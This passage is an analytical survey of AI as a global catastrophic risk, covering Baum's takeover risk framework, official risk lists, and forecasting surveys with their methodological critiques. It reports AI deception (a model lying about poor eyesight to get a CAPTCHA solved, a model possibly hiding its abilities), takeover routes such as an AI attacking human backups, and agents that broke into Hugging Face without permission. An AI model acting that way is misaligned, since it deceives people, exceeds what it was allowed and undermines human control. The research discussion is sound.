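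Prevention might fail because the people who could reduce the danger have too little reason to do so. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, reported that expert panels on AI and cybersecurity had identified this problem. Incentives and liability rules often reward companies for letting risk build up. Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about the most advanced AI, while underfunded public bodies have to handle a crisis. The US National Academies, in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, expect AI to favour attackers at first by reducing the time and skill a cyberattack takes. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, says only that the costs "may favour attackers". Both publications also expect AI to help defenders.

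The 2025 model adds a latent risk. If utilities stop training staff to run equipment by hand, the loss of skill has no visible effect until the automation fails.

Even so, a blackout lasting a few days would not be a global catastrophe under the stricter definitions. For 10% of the world's population to die, around 800 million people, blackouts would probably have to last for months across much of the world or coincide with a second disaster.

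Someone who thinks only about a sudden AI takeover could miss this case. The AI has no goals of its own and need not be superintelligent, because people direct it. The death toll depends heavily on factors outside AI research, such as spare transformers, manual controls and the variety of equipment in use. Several of these precautions would also help after a severe solar storm.

The three questions have a blind spot too, because an intelligent opponent, unlike dust, looks for another route when one is closed. A capable AI trying to defeat human resistance could study the backups and attack them first, so a plan built around known weak points might fail when it was needed. Human attackers also adapt, but Bostrom worried about an opponent that plans better than all of them. It would also be hard to name the critical system that had failed if AI systems kept people fed and healthy but permanently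 removed their say over the future, although Bostrom's definition would probably count that outcome as existential. One could address this by adding self-government to the list of critical systems. A defender of the Cambridge approach could also point out that an AI would have to gain control through power grids, computer networks and institutions, so strengthening them would still make takeover harder.

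### Baum's test for takeover

After ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI takeover a public concern, Baum (2024) used risk analysis in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* to examine how close existing systems were to being able to take over. A large language model is an AI that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and produces text in response to requests.

He considered two routes. In the first, one system rapidly gains overwhelming abilities and seizes control, as in *Superintelligence*. In the second, people hand over more and more of the economy to many AI systems because the systems work well, until removing them would be disastrous. The second route resembles the Cambridge account of vulnerability, since much of the harm comes from growing dependence.

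From earlier writing, above all Bostrom's, Baum took six abilities that an AI might need in order to take over, and added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic. He expressed the risk as a product:

R = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, given that ability)

The first probability depends on the six abilities and the second on the goals. If either probability is close to zero, so is the risk. Baum compared each characteristic with published evidence about the models of the time rather than giving numbers, because too little is known about what takeover would require.

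| Characteristic | What Baum found in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Models could help train themselves in narrow areas, but human-led research drove progress |
| Strategy | Poor, even on simple planning tasks |
| Manipulating people | Some success at deception, limited by frequent errors |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but no sign of the autonomy needed |
| Developing technology | Useful to human scientists, but not able to lead research |
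| Economic productivity | Promising, but unreliable and not yet profitable |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain |

The evidence on strategy included a small test in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still make sense when their word order is reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob." GPT-4 failed even with a hint. On manipulation, Baum cited a model that persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by falsely claiming to have poor eyesight.

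Baum concluded that the models of 2024 fell far short of what takeover would need, and that the probability of their being able to do it was low, "perhaps very low". He did not put it at zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, takeover might require less than people assumed, or a model might be hiding what it could do. On his website he now says the models fell short on all seven characteristics, but in the paper he was less definite about goals. He wrote that a system built to predict text could in principle seek all the world's computers for that purpose, but that a system with no understanding of the world might never form such an aim.

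Baum was more uncertain about later models, because experts disagreed about whether the same methods would keep producing new abilities. He mainly recommended watching for progress on the seven characteristics and being ready to halt development if it occurred. He thought stronger measures were premature. In 2023, Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide moratorium on more advanced models, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that violated it. Baum objected that such a policy could raise the risk of nuclear war, since some of the leading AI developers are in nuclear-armed states. He used the same reasoning in the asteroid case, and a researcher concerned only with AI could easily give it too little weight.

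Much of the evidence in the table is now out of date. Models can plan and carry out programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Baum had written that models doing most of the leading research would be "a much bigger concern". In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had cooperated without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Breaking into one company is far from taking control of the world, but the incident narrows the gap Baum saw between a tool for hackers and a system that hacks by itself.

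These are warning signs by Baum's own standard. He published a commentary on AI and cybersecurity in July 2026, and on his website he still calls an imminent takeover unlikely, while admitting to "some worrying uncertainty". In 2025 he had based his scepticism partly on the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", collections of rules of thumb without a general understanding of the world. Even if the theory is right, a large enough collection of such rules might be dangerous. His method has held up better than his conclusion, because anyone can fill in the table again with newer evidence.

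### AI on official lists

Governments and policy groups have mostly listed AI alongside older dangers or treated it as part of them. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a national assessment of global catastrophic risks. Sundaram and Mani quote the Act's examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies". AI is not on the list by name, and they note that the reasons for choosing these hazards are unclear.

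RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024. The assessment covered the five hazards that the Act names, and RAND chose AI as the emerging technology to examine. RAND's researchers considered both the harm AI might cause directly and how it might worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, whose 2016 report set the 10% threshold, takes a narrower view. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. A takeover by a commercial AI system would fall outside this list, but so would a natural pandemic, which few people in the field would call a minor risk. An omission is therefore weak evidence that the foundation thinks a danger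 is small.

The Federation of American Scientists went furthest in treating AI as a factor that changes other risks. It spent 18 months with the Future of Life Institute studying how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity and the armed forces, and published the results in May 2026 as *Converging Risks*. A companion guide for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), lists large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation through fake media and the spread of weapons among the existing dangers that AI makes worse. Angela Kellett of the federation wrote in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist", without denying that it could also create new ones.

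Treating AI as one hazard among many has a practical advantage. Sundaram and Mani report that catastrophic risks are usually governed one at a time, so officials already responsible for nuclear or biological weapons can add AI to their work without waiting for a new institution. AI takeover fits this arrangement badly because no existing treaty body or ministry was set up to deal with an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. Dividing AI among the older hazards could leave nobody responsible for that danger.

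## Estimates of catastrophe and the criticism of the field's methods

Baum gave no number for the risk of an AI takeover, but others have offered numbers since 2008, for AI and for catastrophe in general. Nearly all are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief that an event will happen, because no one can measure how often humanity goes extinct.

### The 2008 survey and *The Precipice*

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, participants gave their best guesses of the chance that each of eight hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%. The highest medians for extinction from a single hazard were 5% each, for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology,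 a hypothetical way of building machines atom by atom.

Participants seem to have seen AI as an all-or-nothing danger. They gave it a 5% chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of killing everyone. Their estimates for the worst natural pandemic fell from 60% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction. They thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but only a hundredth as likely to cause human extinction.

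Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the survey's results "with a grain of salt". They did not give the number of respondents, and they left out blank answers, although some of the blanks may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also more likely than most to expect a catastrophe.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His definition of the term, like Bostrom's, covers more than extinction. His largest figure for a single hazard was 1 in 10, for AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity. He gave about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. His AI estimate started from surveys in which AI researchers gave a roughly even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. It therefore implies about a 1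 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if such machines arrive.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to improve predictions, ran a more careful exercise from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and related subjects. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant events they rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

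The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

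Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, since events would not prove them wrong for decades. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with forecasters' views on long-term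 risk.

The experts' better record on AI progress is therefore only limited evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are more accurate. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

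### Two surveys from 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts a similar question, again defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert sees a 10% chance that AI will cause one and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

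The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. The two-thirds figure does not measure how likely rapid progress is. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

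The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave an estimate of 12% without assuming rapid progress, which was higher than the 2026 panel's estimate assuming rapid progress. AI had advanced faster in the meantime than most forecasters expected, so the difference probably comes more from who was asked than from any fall in the danger.

The other survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher numbers. It was led from MIT and the University of Queensland and questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the following five years if organisations and governments took no additional precautions. The highest figure,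 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

Saeri and colleagues counted more than one million deaths as a catastrophe, a threshold about 800 times lower than 10% of humanity. They also counted more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy, so a costly cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Under the 2008 book's definition, a million deaths would fall in the grey zone. The choice of threshold greatly affects the estimates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the scenario, that one would kill more than 10% of humanity by then.

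The 24 percentages cannot be added together, because one catastrophe could involve several of the risks. They are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the other surveys report medians.

| Source | Event | By | From AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, conference participants | Human extinction | 2100 | 5% | 19% |
| Ord, his own judgement | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | About 2120 | 10% | 17% |
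| 2022 tournament, experts | Population below 5,000 | 2100 | 3% | 6% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | More than 10% die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 20% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | More than 10% die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 9% |
| 2026 panel, experts | More than 10% die within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | 15% (rapid) |
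| Saeri and colleagues, experts | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | Not asked |

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some risk estimates come from a calculation rather than a survey, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. A risk assessment gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

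P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under 1 in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total risk is about 100 times the stated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

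A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. An argument's theory, model or arithmetic can be wrong. For example, NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk of error but never removes it.

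Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at the Oxford conference, since the chance of an error in any human argument is far greater than that.

Ord and colleagues note that the correction hardly matters for moderately high risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That holds only if the argument is probably sound. Arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than calculations in physics, and a flaw in an argument that predicts disaster would usually lower the estimate. If such an argument gives 10%, has an even chance of being unsound, and the risk is otherwise 0.1%, the total is about 5%. Allowing for error would instead tend to raise very low estimates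 for AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a one in a million chance of causing extinction by 2030. They may have allowed for their own errors, but so much confidence about a new technology is hard to justify.

### Weak methods and personal judgement

In 2020, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the field's methods of estimating probabilities. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers kept citing the results of badly applied ones when better ones were available. The review called for a wider range of methods and more openness about their limits. Beard and Hobson endorse that call in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), which reprints the review.

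This criticism is especially relevant to AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check survey estimates against. Weak estimates can also influence later ones. Participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier estimates for AI, four of which were 5%. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds and gave different examples. One of its researchers thought that experts and superforecasters would be less suggestible, but the tournament had not tested this.

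The tournament and the Delphi study partly answer the criticism, since both used large groups and asked for written reasons. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events reveal little about long-term ones. The best defence of such estimates is that governments cannot avoid judging probabilities. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were small, and critics can at least challenge an estimate that is stated explicitly.

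In a 2022 review of *The Precipice*, Baum criticised Ord's reliance on subjective probabilities. Ord had already cautioned that his figures showed only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, so his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI could mean anything from about 3% to 30%. He gave numbers because a phrase like "a small chance" means different things to different readers. His estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. Ord's caveats address the concern about false precision, but another researcher still cannot retrace his steps from the evidence to the 1 in 10 estimate.

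### Volcanoes and the choice of event

Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes seems to be a clear error. Writing in *Nature* in 2022, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at 1 in 6.

The two figures could both be right because they describe different events. Cassidy and Mani estimated the chance of an eruption about the size of Tambora's in 1815, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America but did not threaten human survival. Ord estimated the chance that a supervolcanic eruption at least ten times as large would permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

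The comparison still supports the narrower criticism that researchers who rank hazards only by the chance of existential catastrophe may neglect a disaster that is quite likely to happen and could kill millions. Ord's figures make AI a thousand times as likely as volcanoes to cause an existential catastrophe, but the two would be much closer in a ranking by the chance of a million deaths.

### High risk and the value of the future

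David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that high estimates of risk weaken the longtermist case for reducing it. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in each. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is:

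fr × v/r = fv

Because the risk r cancels out, even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, whether r is 1 in 6 or 1 in 6,000. That is a great deal, but far less than the 10⁵⁴ years of life in Bostrom's calculation.

One reply draws on Ord's view that the present danger will last a few centuries at most. If humanity then becomes much safer, surviving this century leads to a very long future, and the gain is enormous again. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very low and stay there, and he sees little reason to expect this. Some researchers expect a well-designed superintelligence to make humanity safe, but this adds another speculative claim to the argument. Thorstad's model does not lower the probability of an AI catastrophe or affect the case for protecting people alive today, who would have good reason to spend heavily to reduce a 10%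 risk of hundreds of millions of deaths.

In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad also argues that the evidence does not support the field's high estimates. On AI, he doubts that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion, since ideas get harder to find and progress can stall at the slowest step. This objection has become weaker now that models do a growing share of AI research, although faster research need not lead to runaway growth.

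### Values, people and money

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the broadest attack on the field in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, which Beard and Hobson reprint. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", the mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism behind many of the field's best-known books. They argue that, by Bostrom's definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord tried to avoid this problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined until people had time to reflect on it together. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to that potential without first defining it. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

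This objection applies to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI, since people may disagree about whether a future shaped by AI has lost its potential. It hardly affects the tournament and the 2026 panel, which defined catastrophe by the number of deaths. That definition is clearer, but it excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive, which researchers in the field also worry about.

Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist, because it is concentrated in a few rich universities and depends on wealthy donors. They accept that an unpopular view may still be correct. Arguably, an argument is also no worse for coming from a narrow group. Surveys are more exposed to this criticism, because their results depend directly on who takes part. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism may have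 made these experts more worried about AI, or people already worried about AI may have joined the movement.

The Delphi study drew on a wider group, which according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included people from financial companies, governments and AI safety institutes as well as universities. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results. The Delphi experts were also worried, but their answers cannot confirm the tournament's because the experts were judging a much smaller event.

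Some evidence suggests that funders have influenced which risks researchers compare. Hadshar reports that the organisers left detailed questions about pathogens out of the main tournament because funders feared spreading dangerous information. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards. The precaution may have been sensible, and it does not show that funders influenced anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

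Cremer and Kemp also think the field treats technological progress as unstoppable, and they criticise Ord for recommending research into safe AI instead of a halt. As a counterexample, they cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. AI has far more commercial value than weather modification, so stopping it would be harder. Parts of the field have since moved towards their position. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Yudkowsky wanted to go much further.

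### The case for speculation

Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field chooses its priorities. They argue that AI ranks above climate change partly because there is so little evidence about AI that nobody can rule out a scenario in which it kills everyone, whereas climate data limit what researchers can plausibly claim. They would rather ask how much each hazard adds to the overall danger, as in the systemic approach.

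The philosopher Adrian Currie defends speculative research. He argues that scientific careers reward safe projects with predictable results, but a field that studies unprecedented dangers needs to explore many unlikely ideas, because strong evidence may not appear until the catastrophe happens.

The history of AI partly supports Currie. In 2008, people could only speculate that AI systems might work together to break into another organisation's computers. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026, and researchers who had thought about such behaviour early had a head start. But Currie's argument is about what to study, and it gives no reason to put the risk from AI at 10% rather than 1%.
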